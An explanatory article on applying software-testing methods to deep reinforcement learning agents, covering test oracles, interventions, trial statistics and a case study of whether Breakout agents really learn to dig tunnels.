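# Testing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents as Software, and What the Tests Say About Emergent Behaviour

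## What is a software test, and why does a learned agent need one?

Deep reinforcement learning is a way of making software by trial and error. A programmer writes a learning procedure and a rule for scoring attempts at a task, and the procedure adjusts a neural network over millions of steps of practice to raise the scores. The result is an agent, a program that repeatedly observes an environment and chooses actions in it. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) lists game playing, robotics and autonomous driving among the tasks where such agents have done well. Researchers often describe what agents do in words borrowed from people and animals, such as "aims", "avoids", "plans" or "cooperates". Software engineers have tools for checking such descriptions, since they routinely check whether a program does what people say it does. Foley, Tosch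 and colleagues (2018) wrote in *TOYBOX* that agents are "learned software" and need tests as other software does.

### Reinforcement learning in one game

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen and bounces a ball into a wall of bricks at the top. In the version most researchers use, which the Farama Foundation maintains, the player has five lives and four actions: do nothing, fire (which serves the ball), move right and move left. An agent can receive the screen as a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels. It scores points for each brick it destroys, more for some colours than for others.

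The state is the complete condition of the game at one instant, including the paddle's position, the ball's position and direction, and which bricks remain. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. Foley and colleagues note that Atari researchers typically reduce the reward to +1, 0 or −1, depending on whether the score rose, stayed the same or fell. Brick colour therefore no longer affects the reward during training, although it still affects the score that researchers report. The policy is the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to its actions. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, which here is the loss of the last life.

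What the agent learns to maximise is the return. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it as the sum of all rewards from time $t$ onwards. For tasks that never end, that sum can be infinite, so later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = r_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100.

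Researchers put these pieces together as a Markov decision process, which *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes as the tuple $\langle S, A, P, r, \gamma \rangle$:

- $S$ is the set of states.
- $A$ is the set of actions, four of them in Breakout.
- $P(s, a, s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $r(s, a, s')$ is the reward for that step.
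- $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

"Markov" means that the state must contain everything from the past that is relevant to the future. A single frame of Breakout is not enough because it does not show which way the ball is moving. Betten and colleagues add a sixth element, $S_{\text{init}}$, the set of states in which an episode can begin. This set is important for testing because a tester can override it and start the agent somewhere else.

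For a very small game, the policy could be a table with one row per state. Breakout has too many states for this. The Atari console's working memory holds only 1,024 bits, but those bits have $2^{1024}$ possible configurations, roughly a 1 followed by 308 zeros. Even if play reaches only a small fraction of them, nobody could fill in the table. Deep reinforcement learning instead uses a neural network with many layers, hence "deep", to compute an action from the pixels. Training alternates between playing and adjusting the network's numerical weights so that actions followed by high returns become more likely.

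### What a software test consists of

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, reduces testing to two steps, stimulating a system and observing its response. In one of its examples, a tester gives 7 to a program that squares its input and expects 49. The test oracle is whatever decides whether the behaviour seen in a test is right or wrong, in this case by comparing the program's output with 49. *SWEBOK v4*, the IEEE Computer Society's guide to software engineering, says the oracle can be a person or a mechanism and can give a verdict of pass, fail or "inconclusive". *Nexus* (2025), a system that generates oracles automatically, treats the expected result as part of the oracle, so a unit test has two parts, the input and the oracle.

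Betten and colleagues apply this idea to agents. Their test case is a pair $x = (s_0, \text{key})$, where $s_0$ is the starting state and the key fixes every random event in the simulation. Running a policy $\pi$ from $s_0$ produces a trajectory $\tau$, the full record of states, actions and rewards. The oracle maps this record to 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure. In Breakout, $s_0$ might be a board with the ball dropping towards the left edge, and the oracle might check whether the paddle returns it.

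Engineers have many ways of choosing inputs and oracles. *SWEBOK v4* covers all seven of the following, although it calls differential testing "back-to-back testing".

| Kind of test | What the tester does | What it could look like in Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Unit test | Checks one small, separate piece; for an agent, sets up one specific situation and checks for one expected response | The ball drops towards the left edge. Does the paddle return it? |
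| Acceptance test | Checks whether the finished product meets a requirement stated in human terms | Can the agent return a ball served at any angle? |
| Regression test | Repeats earlier tests after a change, in case the change broke something | After further training, does the agent still return the balls it used to return? |
| Fuzzing | Generates and alters large numbers of inputs automatically in search of failures | Thousands of random ball positions and half-broken walls |
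| Metamorphic testing | Changes an input in a known way and checks a rule about how the behaviour should change or stay the same | Mirror the screen. Do moves to the left become moves to the right? |
| Differential testing | Runs two programs on the same input and treats a disagreement as a possible fault | Two agents start from the same board and only one loses the ball |
| Mutation testing | Plants known faults and counts how many the tests detect | Damage the network on purpose. Does any test now fail? |

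None of these methods proves a program correct. *SWEBOK v4* repeats the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's warning that tests can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none, because nobody can run a realistic program on every input.

### Where the analogy strains

The squaring program can be fully specified in one line, $o = i^2$, but nobody has written down the right move for every state in Breakout. If somebody had, there would be little reason to train an agent. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, describes this as a particularly bad case of the oracle problem, the difficulty of knowing what the right output is. The nearest thing to a specification is the reward function, which defines the score but not how the agent should earn it. A simple oracle is enough to detect gross failures. For example, *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for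 Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as a failure if a simulated two-legged robot falls over within 300 steps. There is no equally obvious criterion for "the agent aims at the weak spot in the wall", so a person has to invent one, and other people may reasonably object to it.

Randomness also makes agents difficult to test. Many policies pick actions partly by chance, and many environments contain chance events, so the same test can pass once and fail the next time. Foley and colleagues trained a Breakout agent for 10 million steps; it averaged 407 points, with a standard deviation of 86. To account for this spread, they ran each test condition 30 times. Betten and colleagues instead remove the randomness by fixing the key that determines the environment's chance events and making the agent always take its most likely action. This makes a test repeatable,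 but the policy tested is slightly different from the one that would otherwise play. Neither method addresses randomness in training. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, typically produce agents that behave differently. An agent may therefore pass a test that an agent from another run of the same training program fails.

An agent's decisions also depend on one another. If an image classifier mislabels one photograph, the next is unaffected. In Breakout, a small difference in where the ball meets the paddle changes the angle of the bounce, then the brick it hits, then every later state. *SWEBOK v4* distinguishes a failure, the bad result that a tester sees, from the fault that caused it. When an agent loses the ball, the decisive mistake may have happened many moves earlier. There may also be no such mistake, because some starting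 states are impossible to score from. In one of their tests, Foley and colleagues launched the ball horizontally, and since Breakout has no gravity, it bounced from side to side forever and no agent could have scored. Betten and colleagues guard against impossible tests by keeping a test case only if at least one policy in a varied set passes it.

Finally, a learned agent is hard to test in parts. A programmer can test the function that computes sales tax separately from the one that prints the receipt because somebody gave each function a job, but nobody assigns jobs to the weights in a network. Even for MountainCar, a toy task in which an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill, the agent that Kang and colleagues tested has 134,000 weights, and no small group of them is labelled as the part that brakes. Zhang and colleagues observe that this shifts testing from units to the whole system.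 In 2018 Foley and colleagues could find no common practice in reinforcement learning equivalent to regression testing, and the closest thing they saw to unit testing was training agents on simple classical problems. The table's definition of a unit test avoids the problem by isolating a situation instead of a component. This is a sensible adaptation, but the tester then learns from a failed test when the agent goes wrong, without learning which weights to repair.

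### The agent and the program that trains it

The program that trains the agent is much easier to test, because people wrote it to carry out an algorithm that exists on paper. Ordinary tests therefore apply. For example, an engineer can check that a function computing the return from the rewards 1, 0 and 1 with $\gamma = 0.5$ gives 1.25. Zhang and colleagues note that bugs can occur in the training data, the learning program and the software framework beneath it. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021) classifies the faults specific to deep reinforcement learning programs.

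Testing the training program does not replace testing the agent, because a correct program can produce an agent that lacks the skill its developers report, and an agent can score well despite bugs in the program that trained it. Researchers were slow to start testing agents. Of the 144 papers in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, only one tested reinforcement learning. By July 2026, Kang and colleagues could compare five published fuzzing methods for agents.

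### Why a high score does not settle a claim about behaviour

Emergent behaviour is a pattern of action that nobody programmed or directly rewarded and that appears through training. Breakout has a well-known candidate. The game pays for bricks, and it pays nothing extra for digging a tunnel through one side of the wall and sending the ball in behind it, yet researchers have credited agents with learning to do that. Such a statement is a behavioural claim: it attributes to an agent a named strategy, skill or goal, beyond the score it reaches. (Zhang and colleagues use "emergent" a little differently, for properties that one can understand only by looking at a system as a whole. The two uses overlap, but a property of the whole system can also be one that its developers rewarded.)

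The usual evidence for a claim of this kind is a high score and some footage of the agent playing, but different policies can earn the same score. Imagine three agents that all clear the wall. One aims at particular bricks, another keeps the paddle under the ball and lets the bricks fall in any order, and the third has memorised a sequence of moves that works from the usual start. Foley and colleagues raised the second and third as possible explanations for how their own agents played. Discounting favours the agent that aims, since it collects its rewards sooner, which is a reason to expect training to push towards aiming. But the final score can't show whether training produced an agent that aims, because it is the same in all three cases.

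Cherep, Singh and Maes make the point formally in *Position* (2026), a paper calling for behavioural tests of AI agents. Let $M(\pi)$ be the score of a policy and $\phi(\pi)$ some property of interest, such as its strategy. If there are two policies with

$$M(\pi_A) = M(\pi_B) \quad \text{but} \quad \phi(\pi_A) \neq \phi(\pi_B)$$

then the score does not identify the property. They borrow the word "equifinality" from the behavioural sciences for this situation, in which different routes lead to the same end. It arises in practice. They cite work by Seyde and colleagues from 2021 on controllers restricted to full on or full off, which matched the returns of conventional controllers on standard benchmarks, although such jerky control can damage a physical machine. In a 2023 comparison by Raffin and colleagues, simple oscillators that ignore all sensor readings were competitive with trained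 walking policies on the usual benchmarks. When the sensors became noisy, the trained policies got sharply worse and the oscillators kept working.

In machine learning, "testing" usually means measuring a model on data that its developers held back from training. The result is an average that estimates how the model will do on more data of the same sort. To software engineers, testing is any activity that aims to detect differences between existing and required behaviour, as Zhang and colleagues define it. This kind of test needs a requirement, and the result is whether the software met it. Learned agents have often had neither kind of test. Foley and colleagues point out that Atari researchers commonly train an agent on a game and then report its performance on that same game, where a memorised sequence of actions can look just like skill.

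They also concede that this practice can be defended. If an agent will only ever run in the environment it trained in, fitting that environment closely is not a fault, and the score may be all that anyone needs. Cherep and colleagues similarly accept competition on scores when the score identifies the property in question. They are less convinced that recording several scores instead of one would solve the problem, because two policies can match on every score and still differ in strategy.

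Their alternative is another measurement $B$, taken from the agent's trajectories, that differs whenever the property differs. This requirement is hard to meet because any real test covers a limited number of situations, and two policies that act alike in all of them will get the same result even if they would act differently elsewhere. It is therefore important to choose situations in which the claimed strategy and more mundane alternatives would lead to different actions.

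## How is a claim about an agent's behaviour turned into a test?

A tester begins by writing down what the agent must do. In 2018 Foley and colleagues turned three popular beliefs about Breakout agents into requirements: a trained agent quickly clears any single brick left on the board, it returns the ball whatever the angle of launch, and it quickly opens a tunnel to the top of the screen. They called this acceptance testing. For the tunnel requirement, the procedure runs like this:

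1. State the claim as a requirement. "The agent digs tunnels" becomes "when a single brick blocks a nearly finished tunnel, the agent soon hits that brick".
2. Choose the state to set up. Foley and colleagues removed all the bricks in a column except one, and made a separate board of this kind for every brick in the wall.
3. Fix a pass criterion and a time limit. A trial is a pass if the brick disappears. It is a failure if the agent loses its only life or uses up the equivalent of four minutes of human play, which is 14,400 frames at 60 frames per second.
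4. Run repeated trials, in this case 30 per board.
5. Compare with a control, a condition that lacks the feature in question but otherwise matches the test.
6. Give a verdict: the evidence supports the requirement, counts against it or leaves the matter open.

The weak point in this example is that Foley and colleagues never defined "quickly" with a number. They coloured each brick by the median number of steps the agent took to hit it, from 17 to 400, and judged the pattern by eye. That is fine for exploration, but anyone who disagrees with the conclusion can dispute how few steps count as "quickly".

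A control can supply the missing number. An agent that only keeps the ball in play will eventually hit the last brick in a column. If it typically needs 300 steps, an agent that aims should need clearly fewer, and the tester can write that prediction down before running any trials. Foley and colleagues did use controls in Space Invaders, where the player can shelter under three shields. To test whether an agent uses the shields, they removed two and recorded where the agent spent its time. The agent may favour the spot under the remaining shield even when no shield is there, so they also ran games with all three shields and games with none.

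### Wording a claim so that it can fail

Many claims about agents start from a saliency map, a heat map showing which parts of an image most affect a network's output. A researcher sees the map light up around a tunnel and concludes that the agent is aiming at it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, proposed a template for turning such impressions into hypotheses:

$$X \text{ is salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the agent has learned } R, \text{ resulting in } B$$

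$X$ is a set of things a person can name in the picture, such as bricks. $R$ is a representation, a function of the pixels that the network has learned to compute. $B$ is a behaviour that extends over many frames. The tunnel claim is that the bricks ($X$) are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel ($R$), and as a result it moves the paddle to hit the ball towards the tunnel ($B$).

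To fill in $B$, a claimant must name an observable behaviour. Atrey and colleagues found published claims that name none, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. It is hard to think of an observation that would refute this. The template also separates the claim about behaviour from the claim about representation, which people tend to conflate. The hypothesis fails if the agent doesn't send the ball towards tunnels. If the agent does, $B$ stands but $R$ remains uncertain, because some other representation might produce the same behaviour.

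### Changing one thing at a time

An intervention is a deliberate change to the environment's state or to the network, made to see whether behaviour changes as a claim predicts. If the tester changes more than intended, nobody can tell which change the agent responded to. Atrey and colleagues sort interventions by what they alter:

| Kind | Pixels | Game state | Concepts in the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
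| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Blur a patch of the image |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Change | Same | Reflect the board across its line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Change | Change | Change | Move the player to a new position |

In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" intervention is one that also disturbs other relevant parts of the system. Whether an edit is fat-handed depends on the claim being tested. Sliding the whole wall sideways leaves the tunnel intact, so it can be used to test "the agent aims at tunnels". But it also changes the distance from the ball to the tunnel, which would spoil a test of "the agent aims at tunnels near the ball". Atrey and colleagues tried moving the wall alone, then moving the ball and paddle with it.

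Distortions have a different drawback, which is that they can create images the game could never produce, such as one with a grey patch over the ball. The network's response to such an image may be a poor guide to how the agent plays. Edited game states have a milder form of the same problem. An otherwise full wall with one column hollowed out down to a single brick is a legal board, but the agent has probably never encountered it in training. If the agent fails, it may have no tunnelling strategy, or it may have failed because the board was unfamiliar.

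Foley and colleagues reply that an agent that has learned a concept should perform similarly in similar states. This is reasonable, but someone has to decide which states are similar. A board that is just as unusual but has no tunnel would be a useful second control. If the agent plays normally there, unfamiliarity becomes a less likely explanation.

### What the environment must allow

To set up these situations, a tester has to pause the game, export its complete state in a readable form, edit one part and let the agent play on. Most Atari research uses the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) describes as a layer on top of Stella, a program that imitates the console and runs the original games. The first version of ALE could already save and restore a game, but it saves raw memory and registers, with nothing labelled "ball" or "brick". *Revisiting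 the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) says that the memory and the joystick inputs are enough to work out the next state, so no information is missing, but the tester still has to find out which bits represent what.

Toybox avoids this problem by replacing the original programs. Foley and colleagues rewrote Breakout, Space Invaders and Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, in Rust. Each game has a Config record, which holds what normally stays fixed throughout an episode, and a State record, which holds whatever can change from one frame to the next. A tester can export either record as structured text, edit it in Python and load it back without recompiling the game. In one Amidar test, a few lines of Python empty the list of enemies, add five that chase the player on sight, and start 30 trials. Each experiment took fewer than 200 lines, not counting the code that loads the agents. Speed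 also matters because training takes millions of steps. On a laptop, Toybox's Breakout ran at about 230,000 frames per second, compared with 52,000 for ALE, but the standard Python interface cut these rates to 7,200 and 3,400.

Amidar also shows why a tester sometimes has to edit the rules as well as the positions. The enemies in the original game seem to move in fixed loops, which the program probably reads from a lookup table. If a tester moves an enemy next to the player, the enemy jumps to the next position in the table one frame later, which undoes the intervention. Foley and colleagues therefore had to replace the movement rule before they could test whether an agent avoids enemies.

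Foley and colleagues could not copy the original games exactly, because the source code is unavailable and nobody wrote a formal specification. Even Atari's manual for Breakout mentions a row of bricks that does not exist. They checked the fidelity of their rewritten games by comparing how well agents learned. For each game, they trained ten agents with each of three standard algorithms and had every agent play 30 games. Scores and rankings were similar in Toybox and ALE for Breakout and Amidar. The Space Invaders scores were not comparable, because Toybox has only the first level.

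Agents with equal scores can use different strategies, so an agent could in principle learn one trick in ALE and another in Toybox. A Toybox test therefore gives direct evidence about agents trained in Toybox, but only indirect evidence about the ALE agents that inspired the original claims.

In 2019 Foley and colleagues wrote that ALE could run none of their tests, but this is no longer quite true. The Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* list a command for writing to the game's memory, added in September 2021, and *HackAtari* (2024) alters original games by overwriting memory values that correspond to particular objects. Editing memory keeps the real game, but testers have to work out the right memory cells for each new game. Toybox is easier to edit but covers only three games. According to its documentation, Toybox is confirmed to work with Python 3.6 and 3.7, which are now old versions,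 and the libraries it relies on may break with others.

### Why watching is not enough

In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) made the general case for intervening. They built six small grid worlds, each with a question that footage alone could not answer. In one, an agent walks through a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of one arm. The floor is either grass or sand. During agent A's training, the type of floor always indicated which side the pill was on. Agent B trained on every combination of floor and side. In mazes like those A trained on, both agents collect the pill almost every time.

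Let $T$ be the arm the agent chooses and $R$ the arm with the pill, with $l$ for left. The ordinary conditional probability $P(T=l \mid R=l)$ describes games in which the pill happened to be on the left. For both agents it is 0.996. The probability that answers the question is the one for games in which the tester puts the pill on the left, whatever the floor. Causal analysis writes this with a "do":

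$$P(T=l \mid \text{do}(R=l)) = P(\text{grass})\,P(T=l \mid R=l, \text{grass}) + P(\text{sand})\,P(T=l \mid R=l, \text{sand})$$

The sum averages over the two floors, weighted by their usual frequencies, which breaks the link between floor and pill. An agent that follows the floor will end up on the left about half the time, wherever the pill is. The result was 0.536 for agent A and still 0.996 for agent B. When the experimenters changed the floor instead, A's choice followed the floor and B's did not.

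Another maze tested memory. A tile at the start of a wide corridor showed the agent which way to turn at the end, when the tile was no longer visible. An agent whose network had no memory still turned correctly about 98% of the time. It walked along one wall or the other depending on the tile, so its position served as a reminder. When the experimenters pushed it to the opposite wall partway along, its success rate fell to 11% for one kind of tile and below 1% for the other, while an agent with internal memory stayed above 99%. Someone who had watched only the successful runs could easily have concluded that both agents had memory.

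An average can also hide where an agent fails. In a third environment, an agent trained only with rewards in the southern part of a room. It collected 97% of rewards when tested in the same area, but only 71% when the experimenters moved them to the west, 51% in the east and 23% in the north.

Déletang and colleagues' simulator allows unusually good controls. Fixing the random seed completely determines a run, so the tester can rewind to any step, change one thing and start a new branch that is identical to the old one up to that step.

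These experiments show that the method can work, but they were easy cases. The team had trained the agents to differ and knew what the answers should be. The floor was also an obvious factor to test, because the environment contained little besides a pill and a floor. Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right hypothesis takes ingenuity and labour, and that they did not know how to automate it. They also give no confidence intervals for their estimates.

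### Testing an agent's predictions

Some agents look ahead before they act, and a tester can check what they predict as well as what they do. Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Value*, adapted a method called CheckList, which other researchers had developed for testing language software. Their agent plays Tug-of-War, a strategy game in which two players buy buildings that produce troops, and the troops march on the opponent's bases. Before each purchase, the agent builds a tree of possible moves and predicted states, two steps deep. The tester writes query rules, each describing something that should never, or hardly ever, appear in the tree, and the software finds every match. There are three classes of rule:

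- A static-state rule concerns a single predicted state. For example, there should be no troops of a given type if the player has no building that produces them.
- A transition rule concerns the step from one state to the next. A base's health, for instance, can never go up.
- A symmetry rule compares predictions for a situation and its mirror image. Swapping the top and bottom lanes of the map should swap the predicted chances of winning in them.

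The agent won 80% to 90% of its games against a range of opponents. Its developers then examined one game it lost. In 26,540 of the 103,520 predicted transitions, the enemy's top base regained health, which the rules forbid. Another 663 predicted states contained a type of troop that no building could have produced.

It is unclear whether these mistakes caused the agent to lose the game. The developers chose the game because the agent had lost it, and they do not report how many such mistakes it made in games it won. A wrong prediction in one branch also does not necessarily change what the agent buys.

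Lam and colleagues also asked seven graduate students, none of whom knew the game, to write their own rules after a half-hour tutorial. Of the 126 rules they wrote, 98 followed from the rules of the game and 12 described things that usually hold. The other 16, about one in eight, were wrong and could have led to false reports of faults. The method applies to fewer agents than Toybox-style tests because it needs predicted states that people can read. It cannot be used on agents such as DeepMind's MuZero, which plans with internal codes that nobody can reliably translate.

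### How many trials?

Suppose an agent passes 24 of 30 trials. The observed pass rate $\hat p$ is 80%, but another 30 trials would probably give a slightly different number. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $n = 30$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 90%. If the requirement was a pass rate of at least 75%, the result is inconclusive.

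Now suppose the same agent passes 27 of 30 trials in the control condition. The 95% interval for the difference between the two pass rates runs from about −9 to +29 percentage points, so the intervention may have had no effect, even though the agent's pass rate was lower with it.

An unreliable agent can also pass every trial. One that fails one time in ten has a probability of $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%, of getting through 30 trials without a failure. Thirty clean trials therefore rule out failure rates much above 10%, but not rates slightly below it. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 clean trials.

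These calculations assume that the trials are independent. If the game is deterministic and the agent always takes its most likely action, 30 trials from the same state will be identical, so the tester has to vary the starting state or the random events.

### One agent, or the algorithm that trained it?

More trials give a better estimate of how one agent behaves. They give no information about how much agents from the same training algorithm differ, because the tester has only one of them. Suppose a tester trains $K$ agents with different random seeds and runs $n$ trials of each. The variance of the overall pass rate is then

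$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{agents}}^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{trials}}^2}{Kn}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{agents}}^2$ measures how much the agents' true pass rates differ and $\sigma_{\text{trials}}^2$ measures the variation between trials of the same agent. Raising $n$ shrinks only the part due to trials. With a single agent, the uncertainty about the algorithm remains even after a million trials.

The differences between agents can be large. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 agents per task with PPO, the algorithm used for Foley and colleagues' 2018 Breakout agents. On a task of swinging a pendulum upright, about 30 of the 100 failed. A researcher who trained three such agents would have a 34% chance of seeing no failures, and one who trained ten would have a 3% chance. Tanaka and Mahmood also warn that a small standard error does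 not mean the agents are alike. The standard error measures uncertainty about the average, and it shrinks with more runs even if the agents vary just as much.

Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, studied how scores vary between agents trained the same way and between games played by the same agent. They trained ten agents with each of three algorithms on five Atari games, then had every agent play 100 games. In one set of ten, all the agents had much the same wide spread of scores, so a few games from each could have made them look different when they weren't. In another set, trained on Q\*bert, each agent's scores fell into two clusters, and few games ended near the average of 2,425, which lay between them. They recommend publishing the whole distribution. They also warn about choosing the best of several agents by score, because the winner will often have been lucky.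 One remedy is to test the chosen agent again on fresh games and report only those results.

Training enough agents takes a lot of computing. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that most studies use three to ten training runs, and that even five runs on each of 50 Atari games take more than 1,000 days on a graphics processor. They trained 100 runs of each of five algorithms on an Atari benchmark that needs less computing, and found that reliable median scores needed 50 to 100 runs, well above the 20 or 30 that researchers commonly thought sufficient. When that many runs are impractical, they recommend publishing intervals instead of single numbers. They add that fixing the random seed does not always reproduce a run, because calculations on graphics processors can vary slightly.

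The number of agents needed to test a behavioural claim depends on the claim's wording. One agent can show that an algorithm is able to produce a skill, if it passes enough trials, but testing a claim about what the algorithm usually produces requires many agents. Foley and colleagues used two PPO agents in their 2018 Breakout tests, one trained for 10 million steps and the other for 50 million. If both fail a test, PPO does not always teach the skill, but other PPO agents may still have learned it.

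## Do Atari agents use the strategies credited to them?

In February 2015, Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Nature* an agent that learned dozens of Atari games from the pixels and the score, using a network they called a deep Q-network (DQN). The network estimates the return from each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. They wrote that in some games DQN discovers "a relatively long-term strategy". Their example was Breakout, where the agent learns to "first dig a tunnel around the side of the wall" so that the ball can destroy many bricks from behind.

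This claim applies only to ordinary games and to the side of the wall, so it does not imply that the agent would aim at a tunnel anywhere else.

### How the claim grew

Other accounts went further. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), a blog post published the same week, described "surprisingly far-sighted strategies". PBS reported that DQN had figured out how to tunnel, which the research team hadn't thought of. *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) quotes a widely shared video in which the system, after 240 minutes of training, "realizes" that tunnelling is the most effective way to beat the game. An agent that tunnels at the left edge in every game would fit the wording in *Nature*. To fit the video's wording, it would also need to have judged tunnelling better than the alternatives, and it is hard to think of an observation that would show it hadn't.

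Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, trained an agent with A3C, a later DeepMind algorithm, and reported that it takes a single frame to enter or leave a "tunneling mode". Their evidence was a saliency map in which the far left of the wall lit up and stayed lit for 70 frames. They also wrote that it was unclear how such agents learn and represent tunnelling.

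Marcus denied that DQN had learned what a tunnel or a wall is. He argued that it had only approximated breaking through walls "within a narrow set of highly trained circumstances", and that crediting it with more was what animal psychologists call an overattribution. He relied on *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017), which tested A3C agents on altered versions of its own Breakout game. In one version, a group of bricks reappeared in a random place whenever the ball hit it, so a player had to aim to score well. The A3C agents that saw only the screen averaged 6.8 points, while the paper's own system, which learns the game's rules and plans with them, averaged 21.4.

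This is weak evidence about aiming, because the A3C agents had only 200,000 frames of practice, against 40 million for the agent that Greydanus and colleagues studied. Kansky and colleagues also give no score for them in the unaltered game, so it is unclear whether they had trouble with aiming in particular or with the game as a whole. In a more informative experiment by Kansky and colleagues, hitting bricks of six colours earned a point and hitting bricks of two other colours lost a point. The bricks were in random positions during training, but in the test all the good ones were in one half of the wall and the bad ones in the other. The A3C agents, which had trained until their scores levelled off, showed no preference for the good half. They averaged −3.8 points, with a wide spread, which is about what one would expect from a player that returns the ball without aiming.

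### Three requirements for two Breakout agents

In 2018 Foley and colleagues tested tunnelling directly, along with two more basic skills. Their PPO agent with 10 million steps of training averaged 407 points in Toybox, and the one with 50 million averaged 777, with a standard deviation of 154. The maximum score is 864, from clearing two walls worth 432 points each. *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (2026) lists scores of 790 for Agent57 and 837 to 864 for R2D2, two later and much more elaborate agents. The longer-trained Toybox agent was therefore a strong player, so poor play in general would not explain a failure to tunnel.

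All three tests had the same 30 trials per condition, single life and four-minute limit, and each trial covered only one wall.

An agent that understands the game should quickly hit any single brick left on an otherwise empty board. The median time ranged from about 20 steps for some bricks to about 400 for others. Foley and colleagues found no symmetry between bricks in mirror-image positions, though they had expected similar times. The agent with more training cleared many more bricks quickly, but its slowest bricks took as long as the other agent's. Foley and colleagues suggested that an agent may be faster with bricks that were often the last ones left in training. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) had described a related problem in a DQN, where the ball would settle into a fixed path that missed the few remaining bricks.

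The agents did much better at returning the ball from any angle. They could score from launch angles that they had probably never met in training. The agent trained for 50 million steps cleared the whole wall at least once from every angle except horizontal, from which scoring is impossible. That is a generous standard, since an agent that clears the wall only 10% of the time has a 96% chance of doing so at least once in 30 trials. The average scores were well below the maximum and varied a lot.

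The 50-million-step agent also had trouble with vertical launches. It sometimes kept the paddle under the ball and hit it straight up the middle repeatedly, without making progress. The agent returns every ball, so it technically meets the requirement. This looks like a failure only because Foley and colleagues measured the score.

A Breakout agent that exploits tunnels should quickly hit the last brick in a nearly finished tunnel, whichever column it is in. Neither agent did. However the bricks were arranged, the 10-million-step agent tended to send the ball to the right side of the wall, and the 50-million-step agent tended to send it to a column in the centre. Foley and colleagues felt "comfortable rejecting the hypothesis" that the agents exploit tunnels.

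They reported the angle and tunnel tests again in 2019, with a PPO agent trained for 50 million steps. This time they specified the 72 launch angles, five degrees apart, and again found the agent resilient but erratic. In the tunnel test, the agent cleared one central column very quickly. It was somewhat slower with the column to its left and some bricks at the upper left, and slower still with everything else. These results should not count as an independent replication, because they match the 2018 results so closely that the agent may well be the same one.

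### Which claim did the tunnel test refute?

The agents usually hit the brick. Median times ranged from 17 to 400 steps, far inside the four-minute limit. If those medians include failed trials, the agent succeeded at least half the time on every board. The test counts against the stronger claim that these agents recognise a nearly finished tunnel and aim at it wherever it is.

The tests don't refute the claim in *Nature*, because an agent can dig a tunnel without recognising one. Breakout's wall is six bricks deep, so an agent that keeps sending the ball to the same column will break through after six hits. The ball then bounces between the ceiling and the top of the wall, and the agent earns rewards rapidly. Training strengthens whatever habit sent the ball there. This could also explain why each agent had its own favourite place. Nobody has shown that tunnelling arises in this way, but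 the explanation fits the test results.

There is good evidence that agents tunnel in ordinary games. Zahavy and colleagues recorded the activity of a DQN's last hidden layer in 120,000 game states, grouped similar states together and traced how play moved between groups. The agent carved a tunnel on the left side of the wall. Once play entered the groups of states where the agent was tunnelling, it stayed in them until the tunnel was finished, and the network's estimate of future reward rose as fewer bricks blocked the way. This matches what Mnih and colleagues described. The A3C agent that Greydanus and colleagues studied also tunnelled at the far left. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) shows a DQN variant that still breaks through the wall and makes fewer decisions while the ball is trapped behind it. None of these studies moved the tunnel, so their results fit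 both an agent that looks for tunnels and one that habitually hits one side.

*Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (2019) speculates that the agent has no notion of a tunnel and "simply strikes wherever it has managed to strike already". Such an agent should have aimed for the column in the Toybox test that was already missing most of its bricks. The two PPO agents didn't, so the test also counts against this explanation, at least for them.

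### How far the result reaches

Two PPO agents are too few to show what PPO usually produces. They also provide only indirect evidence about DQN, which learns to estimate returns, whereas PPO adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. The nearest thing to a test on another algorithm comes from Atrey and colleagues, who moved the tunnel shown to an agent trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C. But they measured which parts of the image affected the network, not where the ball went.

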